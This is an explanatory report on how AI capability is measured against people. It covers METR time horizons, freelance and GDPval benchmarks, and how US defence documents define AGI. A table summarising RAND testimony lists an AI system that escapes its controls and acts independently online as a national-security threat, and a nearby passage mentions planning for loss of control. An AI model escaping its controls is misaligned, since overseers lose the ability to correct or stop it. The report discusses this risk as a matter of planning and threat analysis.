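Mathematical results from 2026 are the best evidence that models can go beyond what they have read. Kelly and colleagues cite OpenAI's AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem. They also cite a reported formalisation, in the proof-checking language Lean 4, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Retrieval alone can't explain new results, because models can't look them up.

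A model might produce a new proof by recombining known methods. Many human proofs also consist largely of known methods in a new arrangement. If recombination can bring progress on problems that defeated mathematicians for generations, saying that a model only recombines is a weak criticism unless the critic can name something that recombination can't do.

Proofs suit machines unusually well because one success in many attempts is enough. The results also provide little evidence about efficiency in Chollet's sense, since the models had trained on an enormous amount of mathematics.

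The same generation of models still gets simple questions wrong. One question in Humanity's First Exam shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word, and models from several companies got it wrong. Such mistakes are good evidence that the models' abilities don't go together the way people's tend to. We expect anyone who can do advanced mathematics to be able to read a sign, so a model that misreads one can seem not to really think. But the mistakes are weak evidence that the models can't reason, because most were errors of visual perception, and a model that misreads a sign may reason correctly about what it took the sign to show.

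The choice of questions also exaggerates the contrast, much as a collection of optical illusions would make human vision look worse than it is. Kelly and colleagues started with failures that people had shared widely on social media, and "shock value" was one of their criteria for keeping a question.

### Where the views predict different results

If models mainly recombine familiar patterns, they should do worse as problems become less like their training data, even when the problems are no harder for people. If they reason, difficulty should matter more than familiarity. Beger and colleagues wrote 50 new puzzles for their five-test study, and the models passed all five tests on only 1% to 8% of them. These low scores are consistent with recombination, but they could also reflect difficulty, since the researchers judged the new puzzles to be harder than ARC-AGI-1. Their only check on human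 difficulty was to show each puzzle to two or three colleagues. A decisive test would need new and familiar puzzles that ordinary people find equally hard.

It is easier to test a solver on altered versions of a known problem. Changing a name or a colour shouldn't affect a solver who has understood the rule, but one who relies on a surface detail can fail. The evidence so far is mixed. In Humanity's First Exam, the leading models did about as well on the variants as on the originals. In the ConceptARC work, preliminary experiments suggested that models had come to rely too heavily on the numbers that usually encode colours in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

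Mondorf and colleagues tested each rule on ten different grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models they tried, got at least one grid right for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. It got 36% of grids right on "same and different", the concept Firestone's networks had also failed on, compared with 63% overall. This pattern could come from rules that are only partly right or from mistakes in applying the correct rule. Giving the model the same grids several times would help distinguish the two, because a partly right rule should fail on the same grids each time, while mistakes in applying the correct rule should fall on different grids.

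Learning from few examples bears most directly on Chollet's definition. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a very small network from scratch on their puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24 examples, it got 77.4% right, more than any of the large models, which had seen only three. The higher score came from the extra examples, much as Chollet warned.

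Qwen's 63% from three examples looks far more efficient only if we don't count its earlier training. A fair test of efficiency would have to limit that training as well, as in Hassabis's proposal for a system given only the knowledge available in 1910. Researchers would still have to decide how much experience to count for humans. People who care only about results can ignore the efficiency test, but they still need the tests on new and altered problems because their system has to keep working when the questions change.

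## Measuring against human working time and paid work

An employer can judge whether a machine does a job well without settling what intelligence is or whether the machine reasons as people do. Nilsson's employment test relied on this, and so do the expert surveys that define their threshold by work. Researchers have since quantified the idea, for example by measuring how long a task a model can complete, in human working time, or by giving the model paid work and comparing the result with a professional's.

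### Timing people, then running the model

METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated it from 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took people seconds. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

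The method has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task has a range of scores, the pass mark is set to represent human performance.
3. The researchers fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
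4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve has this formula:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is one half. The fit uses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It also gives less weight to similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks (METR, 2026).

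Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of tasks at four lengths, with these results:

| Human time | Observed success | Fitted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 68% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 9% |

On a logarithmic scale the results are symmetrical around two hours, so h is two hours. With natural logarithms, the best-fitting β is about 1.09. For a one-hour task, log 2 − log 1 is 0.69. Multiplying by 1.09 gives 0.76, and σ(0.76) is 68%.

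A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model's chance of success on two-hour tasks is about even on average, but it varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

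### From two hours to a working week

In the original study, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the trend would reach one month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Progress since then has been faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January prediction that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

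METR published new results in November, using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent. If a working week is 40 hours, going from o3's 110 minutes to Astra in under 17 months means doubling about every 3.7 months. At the original rate of doubling every 207 days, the horizon would have reached only about ten hours by then.

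At the newer rate, the horizon would reach one month in spring 2027, more than a year before the earliest date Kwa and colleagues gave. But that calculation assumes the 40-hour figure is accurate, and the horizon's length is much less certain than the fact that it is growing. In the full title of METR's update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure".

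### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

An employer would rarely accept work that fails half the time, so METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It comes from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

In the worked example, the 80% horizon is about 34 minutes, little more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which puts o3's 80% horizon at roughly 18 to 28 minutes.

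This is partly because longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether success decays with task length as a radioactive substance decays with time. If a model had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, and failed half the time by two hours, it would still succeed 80% of the time at about 39 minutes, which accounts for a threefold gap. The observed gap is wider because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Models fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones, so their success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer.

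A model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, a strict improvement on its real performance. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The fitted curve has a single steepness parameter, so a few failures on easy tasks had made it too shallow at both ends. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

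The trend is less sensitive to the choice of success rate. In the original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a single faulty task could distort the result.

### Whose working time counts

Romero and colleagues consider hours of human work a more meaningful scale than a benchmark score, but they point out that METR timed a very specific and biased sample of people. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they had about five years of relevant experience. Though skilled, they approached each task as a new employee or freelancer would, without knowing the project.

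How long a task takes a person depends heavily on how well they know the code. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on a small set of real problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. A two-hour horizon measured with contractors could therefore correspond to between 7 and 24 minutes of a maintainer's work.

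METR also uses only successful attempts to set a task's length. On the longer tasks in the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Those who failed would probably have needed more time, so leaving them out makes the tasks look shorter and the models look weaker. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the horizons to account for the failures and found that they rose by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that would put the horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

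The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If everyone METR timed had been twice as slow, every model's horizon would be twice as long, but the number of months between doublings would stay the same. An error that grows with the length of the task, however, would make the measured doubling time wrong. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the longest tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to check for this kind of error.

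### Too few long tasks

A model's horizon is easiest to estimate when many tasks are shorter than it and many are longer. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take humans eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR reports that it had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, and the other times are estimates.

METR found that 80% of these task-length estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 16 hours could easily take five. Tasks with the longest estimates are also the most likely to be overestimated, because an overestimate can put a shorter task among them. One statistical correction for this noise would cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

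A few tasks can decide the result. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Other models' 50% horizons generally changed by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning problems, including one that it always solved and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks Opus 4.6 is simply very good at optimising programs.

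Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, and it has, but ability did not necessarily grow by the same amount with each doubling.

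### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents whole projects that people have already been paid to do, which avoids the problem of converting working time into difficulty. Its 240 projects come from freelancers in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Each includes a brief, any files the client supplied and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took the freelancer over 11 hours, and the mean was nearly 29.

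Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score is the percentage of projects that pass. Partial success gets no credit, since a client can't do much with half an animation.

In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the roughly 240 projects, or about six. Many failures were basic, such as missing or damaged files and unfinished work. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With that many projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about six points either way, far too small to explain the rise from 2.5%.

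A score of 100% would be well above an ordinary freelancer's level, because the agent has to match someone who had already finished that job successfully. If a second freelancer did all 240 projects, evaluators would surely prefer the original work in some cases. Nobody has measured how often, so the index doesn't show how far 41.3% is from a typical professional's score.

### Documents judged blind

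*GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) covers a wider range of professions. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, engineers and financial analysts, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Most involve producing a document, such as a legal brief, a care plan, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

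Graders from the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, then pick the better one or call it a tie. In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

These percentages count ties as successes, so a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If graders called a tenth of the pairs equal, it would score 55%. GPT-5.4's score is still far above that. But a win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A report that loses because of clumsy formatting counts the same as one that loses because of a disastrous error in the accounts.

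GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both measure AI against real professionals, but their results differ widely. GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in more than four-fifths of GDPval comparisons, while GPT-6 Astra, a newer model from the same company, produced acceptable work on only about a fifth of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. Those projects are generally longer than GDPval tasks, and many require models to produce and check drawings, video or three-dimensional designs, whereas most GDPval tasks end in a written document. A claim that AI "matches professionals" can therefore be true for some kinds of paid work but not others.

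### What the tests leave out

All three measures use tasks that someone has already defined. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that software can check, but in many jobs much of the work is finding out what the client wants or which problem is worth solving. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and surroundings that change during the work. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that performance also drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

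The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding successful answers, which is easy when a program can check them, as in coding and mathematics. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because its value may not be clear for years.

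The tests also leave out most teamwork. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that depend on talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team. GDPval gives the model all its materials at the start, so it never has to get a missing figure from a colleague. All three measures also leave out the physical work that Nilsson's test included.

Learning on the job may be the largest omission. The maintainers of METR's software were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, mainly because they already knew it, and a new employee would gradually close that gap. A model that starts each session from scratch remains a newcomer unless someone gives it good notes. A test of separate tasks can't detect this difference between employees and models, because it gives neither enough time to learn the work.

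Someone also has to take responsibility for the result, and checking it takes time. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of doing a task that takes a person two hours. If checking its work takes half an hour, and the person redoes the task after each failure, the person spends an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 hours, a quarter less than without the model. If checking takes an hour, there is no saving. A model with the same success rate can therefore help a programmer whose automatic tests check the work quickly, but not a lawyer who must read every cited case.

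### Whether success means usefulness

Some evidence suggests that the time horizon greatly overstates what models can do in a real workplace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used Epoch AI's index of benchmark results to estimate the METR horizons of the models that OpenAI and Google used internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes.

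Naam compares horizons projected from other benchmarks with companies' internal figures. The projected horizons are longer, and they fall in a range where METR considers even its own measurements unreliable. If the companies measured tasks by how long their own staff would take, the gap between contractors and maintainers could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Naam also records other objections, including that some of the tasks may have been impossible. These objections help explain why the two horizons differ, but they do less to support the longer one. The companies' figures are the better guide for an employer who wants to know what the model can do for staff who know their work.

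Naam also argues that the real horizon is growing much more slowly than the projected one, at least at OpenAI between June and October. A difference in growth rate challenges METR's trend more seriously than a difference in level. In the original study, performance had improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, but software could score all of those tasks. Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index are better evidence that progress extends beyond such tasks, because people judge the work and the projects came from real clients.

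There is also some direct evidence that AI is useful. Newsroom America reports that another METR study, which was heavily redacted, found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A model can speed up a team without replacing anyone on it, because people can give it the tasks it does well and do the rest themselves.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index. The result is good evidence that the models couldn't yet take over that work unsupervised, but a draft that falls short of the standard can still save an employee time.

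## How national security documents define and use human level

Defence planners can't test the AI systems they plan for, as an employer can, because those systems don't exist yet, and rival countries may build some of them in secret. Official documents often call these systems AGI and describe them by comparison with people. A document may use the comparison to set a date to plan for, describe a rival's goal, or mark the point at which a policy applies. A rough definition may be enough for a plan, but if a rule takes effect when a machine reaches human level, someone has to decide whether it has.

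### From a modest budget to a Manhattan Project

In January 2017 JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, published a report on AI for the Department of Defense. It separated most AI research, which deals with specific tasks, from AGI research, a small field that hoped to build machines able to "successfully perform any task that a human might do". This definition is broader than Gubrud's from 1997, which referred to industrial and military work, because it also covers tasks such as surgery and stand-up comedy. JASON didn't need a test for it, since it was only describing what some researchers were aiming at. JASON thought AGI was more famous than its results justified, and advised the department to spend modestly on it and give more support to AI that helps people do their work.

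In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

The two halves of that description set very different standards. A machine that matched a typical adult in every domain could meet the first half. To meet the second, it would have to beat the best mathematician, the best novelist and the best negotiator. On Google DeepMind's scale, the first standard corresponds to Competent and the second to Superhuman. The commission didn't attach a test to either half. The original Manhattan Project hardly needed one, because a nuclear explosion was clear proof of success.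 A national AGI programme would have to decide when it had finished, and a rival that used the easier half could announce success years earlier.

### A million expert programmers

Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, gave a more concrete example in his March 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked what the government would do if a leading AI company announced a model that could produce the equivalent of a million programmers "as capable as the top 1% of human programmers".

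This is much more precise than the commission's description, since it specifies a skill, a reference population, a percentile and a quantity. But it isn't AGI in any of the usual senses, because a machine could program that well and do little else. Much of the danger also comes from the quantity, because a million excellent programmers could look for flaws in many computer systems at once, whereas one more would hardly matter to a large country.

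Mitre used the example to introduce five problems that AGI might cause.

| Problem | Mitre's description | Ability it seems to require |
|---|---|---|
| A "wonder weapon" | One country gains a decisive lead, for example by finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyber defences | Exceptional skill at hacking |
| A shift in the balance of power | Armies adopt AGI widely and upset existing contests, such as hiding against finding | Useful skill at many military jobs |
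| A "malicious mentor" | Non-experts get an explanation of the specific steps towards a dangerous weapon | Expert knowledge of one subject and skill at teaching it |
| An independent actor | A system escapes its controls and acts for itself online | Skill at programming and the ability to act without supervision |
| Instability | Countries and companies race for dominance, and the race leads to conflict | None, if people believe AGI is close |

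Only the shift in the balance of power clearly requires something close to human breadth. A malicious mentor could help a beginner build a weapon and still be very bad at geometry, planning and conversation about anything except the weapon. The relevant comparison is with what the same beginner could have found out without help, rather than with an expert.

Instability depends on what governments believe, so a country that thinks its rival is about to reach AGI may act rashly even if the rival is far from it. A vague definition of AGI makes this worse, because no evidence about the rival's machines could clearly prove the fear wrong.

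In his spoken remarks, Mitre didn't define AGI or propose a test for it. He recommended that officials learn what the technology can do now, try it on specific national security tasks, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. Officials could do all of this without agreeing on whether any system is AGI.

### The definition that Congress left out

Later in 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill, *S. 2604* (2025), that would have required the Department of Defense to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The bill defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks.

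Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also use the phrase "most cognitive tasks", but they add a percentile and a comparison group of skilled adults, which the bill did not. The word "potential" makes the bill's definition looser still. A strict reader would call a system AGI only once it had matched people, while a generous one could apply the term to a half-trained model that might eventually do so. The bill included no test and assigned nobody to decide whether a system qualified.

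The provision for the committee became law in December 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy act. The enacted text, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), uses the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) four times but never defines it. Congress kept the bill's definition of "innovation ecosystem", a regional network of companies, universities and government institutions, but dropped its definition of AGI.

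| | S. 2604, as introduced | Section 1535, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" | None |
| Systems that need a policy or strategy | AGI | AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including any that "approach or achieve" AGI, and "advanced or general purpose" AI |
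| What to find out about rivals | Their progress towards AGI | Their likely uses of AI, including "any pursuit or development" of AGI |
| Human control | Only general ethical and policy guardrails | Guardrails, plus the effects on commanders and people's ability to override the system |
| Report due | 31 January 2027 | 31 January 2027 |

Section 1535 takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the 2019 defence act, which includes systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action". This definition compares the kinds of things machines and people do, not how well they do them, so it can't supply the missing threshold.

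Besides human level, the enacted text also uses existing machines as a benchmark. The committee's policy must cover systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, but the section doesn't give a date for "existing". If it means December 2025, when the act became law, the policy presumably covers GPT-6 Astra. If it means the time of reading, the policy can't cover any system already built. Congress probably meant future systems in general, and the committee can read it that way.

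Leaving AGI undefined lets the committee start work without first settling an argument that has divided researchers for decades, but this becomes a problem when the committee has to forecast. Under Section 1535, it has to analyze technologies that could lead to AGI "across multiple time horizons". In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the forecast dates for two descriptions of human-level machines were decades apart. If the committee gives a date without a definition, Congress won't know what to prepare for by then.

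In the meantime, other people have to supply a definition. DefenseScoop's article on the provision, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), uses a description from IBM, in which AGI can match or exceed people "across any task". "Any" is a far higher standard than the "most" in Rounds's bill, so readers of the article and readers of the original bill could expect the same committee to prepare for quite different machines.

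It isn't clear how much the committee has done. As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign that the department had set it up by the 1 April deadline or that it had met. The department doesn't have to announce either step, so this is weak evidence of delay. But the act gives the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires only one meeting every three months, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due. The department must publish the unclassified part of the report, so outsiders should be able to see whether the committee adopted a definition of AGI.

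### What a rival is trying to achieve

With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of proposals for next year's defence act, includes adding an assessment of China's "progress toward artificial general intelligence" to the Pentagon's annual report on the country's military.

To assess progress toward AGI, analysts need both a definition of AGI and a way to measure how far away it is. Researchers disagree about how to measure that distance even when they have full access to a model, as they did over how to combine GPT-5's scores. Analysts judging an unreleased Chinese model would have much less information. They might also miss important advances, since a country could make rapid progress in drones or codebreaking without getting noticeably closer to AGI.

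The U.S. Intelligence Community's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), its official evaluation of threats to the country, is the main public statement of what American intelligence agencies think. It calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Kozlowskyj's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) reports the agencies' judgement that China aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030.

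That judgement includes a date and a rival's aim, but it compares two countries rather than machines and people. Whether China leads the world or comes second, its systems could be well below human level or far above it. "Leader" also needs a measure, because one country might have the best models while the other has more chips or uses AI more widely in its factories and armed forces. Still, analysts can track each of these separately without deciding whether any machine is as intelligent as a person.

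The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a more specific forecast in May 2025 of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027. It judged that AI would almost certainly keep making parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, but that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and skilled people would have to stay involved. British intelligence assessments use such words for set ranges of probability, and "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, so the centre was allowing a considerable chance that such attacks would happen. People may argue about whether a particular attack was "advanced", but investigators could observe such an attack, so the forecast can turn out to be wrong.

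### The same technology under a new name

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI".

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the name went from a speech to official policy in about a week. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence".

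The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Statutes keep the old term, and agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

For now, "Super Intelligence" means anything that an existing federal statute defines as AI, which is any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so both a spam filter and Deep Blue qualify.

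The order's reasons are much grander than its definition. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes a passage saying that today's leading systems increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". The new name applies equally to systems that are decades old, even though this wording suggests that machines have crossed a threshold. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the name doesn't represent a new technological milestone.

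The definition may change. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to submit legislative language defining Super Intelligence, along with possible changes to the legal definition of AI. No public report of a proposal had appeared by 6 December, when Giella was still quoting the original definition, but Kratsios may have submitted one privately by the deadline.

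Wiley's lawyers expect any proposal to build on a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September, in which he stressed economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness. None of these themes specifies how capable a machine must be. Congress would also have to pass the new definition, and Representative Ted Lieu has promised that from next year it won't use "SI" for AI in general. He would keep the term for a leading language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

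### How to read official documents after the renaming

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far above human level. Before the order, a federal report that a rival's navy was using "super intelligence" would have been an extraordinary claim, but the phrase might now refer to software that recognises ships in photographs.

The Pentagon's main AI office, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office, is now called the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent reports that its programmes and partnerships were to continue "uninterrupted under the new banner". Someone who knew only the research meaning of "superintelligence" might easily think the Pentagon had opened a new department for machines that surpass people.

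Agencies don't apply the rule consistently either. Giella found that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, refers to "Super Intelligence" and later uses "AI" four times, so a reader could reasonably think these were two technologies. Outside the federal executive, many people still use the old vocabulary. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?* (2026) that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal setting.

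Some politicians use "superintelligence" in its research sense. Less than a week before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The pause would be redundant if "artificial superintelligence" covered all AI, as "Super Intelligence" does under the federal definition, which includes spam filters.

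The steering committee's report will come from the executive branch, so the order applies to it. But section 1535 is a statute and keeps its original terms, including "artificial general intelligence". If the report follows both, AGI will be one kind of Super Intelligence. Researchers, by contrast, describe superintelligence as something that might come after AGI.

In federal documents written after 29 September 2026, it is safest to read "Super Intelligence" as "AI" unless the document defines it otherwise. A sharp rise in official mentions of super intelligence that autumn is evidence that agencies obeyed the order, not that they had become more worried about machines surpassing people. Foreign governments may take the new name as a claim about what American machines can do, which could feed the kind of race that Mitre warned about.

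### Human level or specific capabilities

Security planners have good reasons to want a broad term such as AGI. A list of dangerous capabilities covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, and a general system could do harm in other ways. A broad term also gives legislators, officers and companies a common name for such systems. Rounds used it to propose a committee of very senior people, and Basumallik and colleagues think the committee could make the Pentagon prepare for changes it might otherwise neglect.

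A broad phrase in a statute also stays useful longer than a specific performance standard. Basumallik and colleagues note that such standards may quickly become outdated and be difficult to change once they are written into law. If Congress had set a pass mark on a 2023 benchmark, for example, that mark might already be useless.

Human level has a serious weakness as an early warning, though, because machines don't acquire human abilities all at once, as GPT-5's uneven profile showed. A model could become brilliant at hacking while still unable to learn a job over several months. A government that waited for a machine to match people at most cognitive tasks might get its warning after the first "wonder weapon" had been used against it. The words "approach or achieve" in section 1535 are meant to cover systems that haven't reached human level yet, but they help only if someone decides how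 close a system must be to count.

A common language also helps less than it seems to, because officials who use the same word with different definitions may think they agree when they don't. The US–China Commission wrote of surpassing the best people at every task, Rounds of matching people at most cognitive tasks, and IBM of matching them at any task. The Super Intelligence order adds to the confusion by using the usual name for systems above human level to refer to all of these systems.

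Specific capabilities are easier to turn into rules. Officials could build on Mitre's example by deciding in advance to tighten security when a model finds exploitable flaws as well as the top 1% of human programmers, and testers could try to measure whether it does. The rule would rightly apply even to a system that failed at everything else.

Another part of the 2026 defence act, section 1533, avoids the question of human level by telling the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses and to set the level of assessment according to the risk of each use. But the required assessments cover only "major" systems, those with at least 500 users a year in the department, and exclude systems used solely for research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. The Pentagon also has until January 2028 to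 finish the assessments, and companies will release many new models before then.

On balance, specific capabilities are better triggers for action, and human level is more useful as a reason to plan broadly. Section 1535 mostly uses it as a reason to plan. The committee's report is due on a fixed date whether or not anyone thinks AGI is near, so leaving the term undefined does limited harm. It would do much more harm if Congress made spending, export controls or military authority depend on the arrival of AGI. Congress would then need a definition and someone to apply it, as Microsoft and OpenAI once did.

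## How security evaluators compare models with human experts

Government testers mostly measure specific capabilities rather than general human-level intelligence. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models on tasks that could be dangerous or strategically important. When they compare models with humans, they usually choose a particular kind of expert, such as a biologist with a PhD or someone with ten years of experience in cybersecurity. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, mentions AGI only as a possible result of current progress.

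Testers measure models against people in three ways. They give models and experts the same questions, rate tasks by the skill or time a person would need, or compare people who have a model with people who don't.

### The same questions for models and experts

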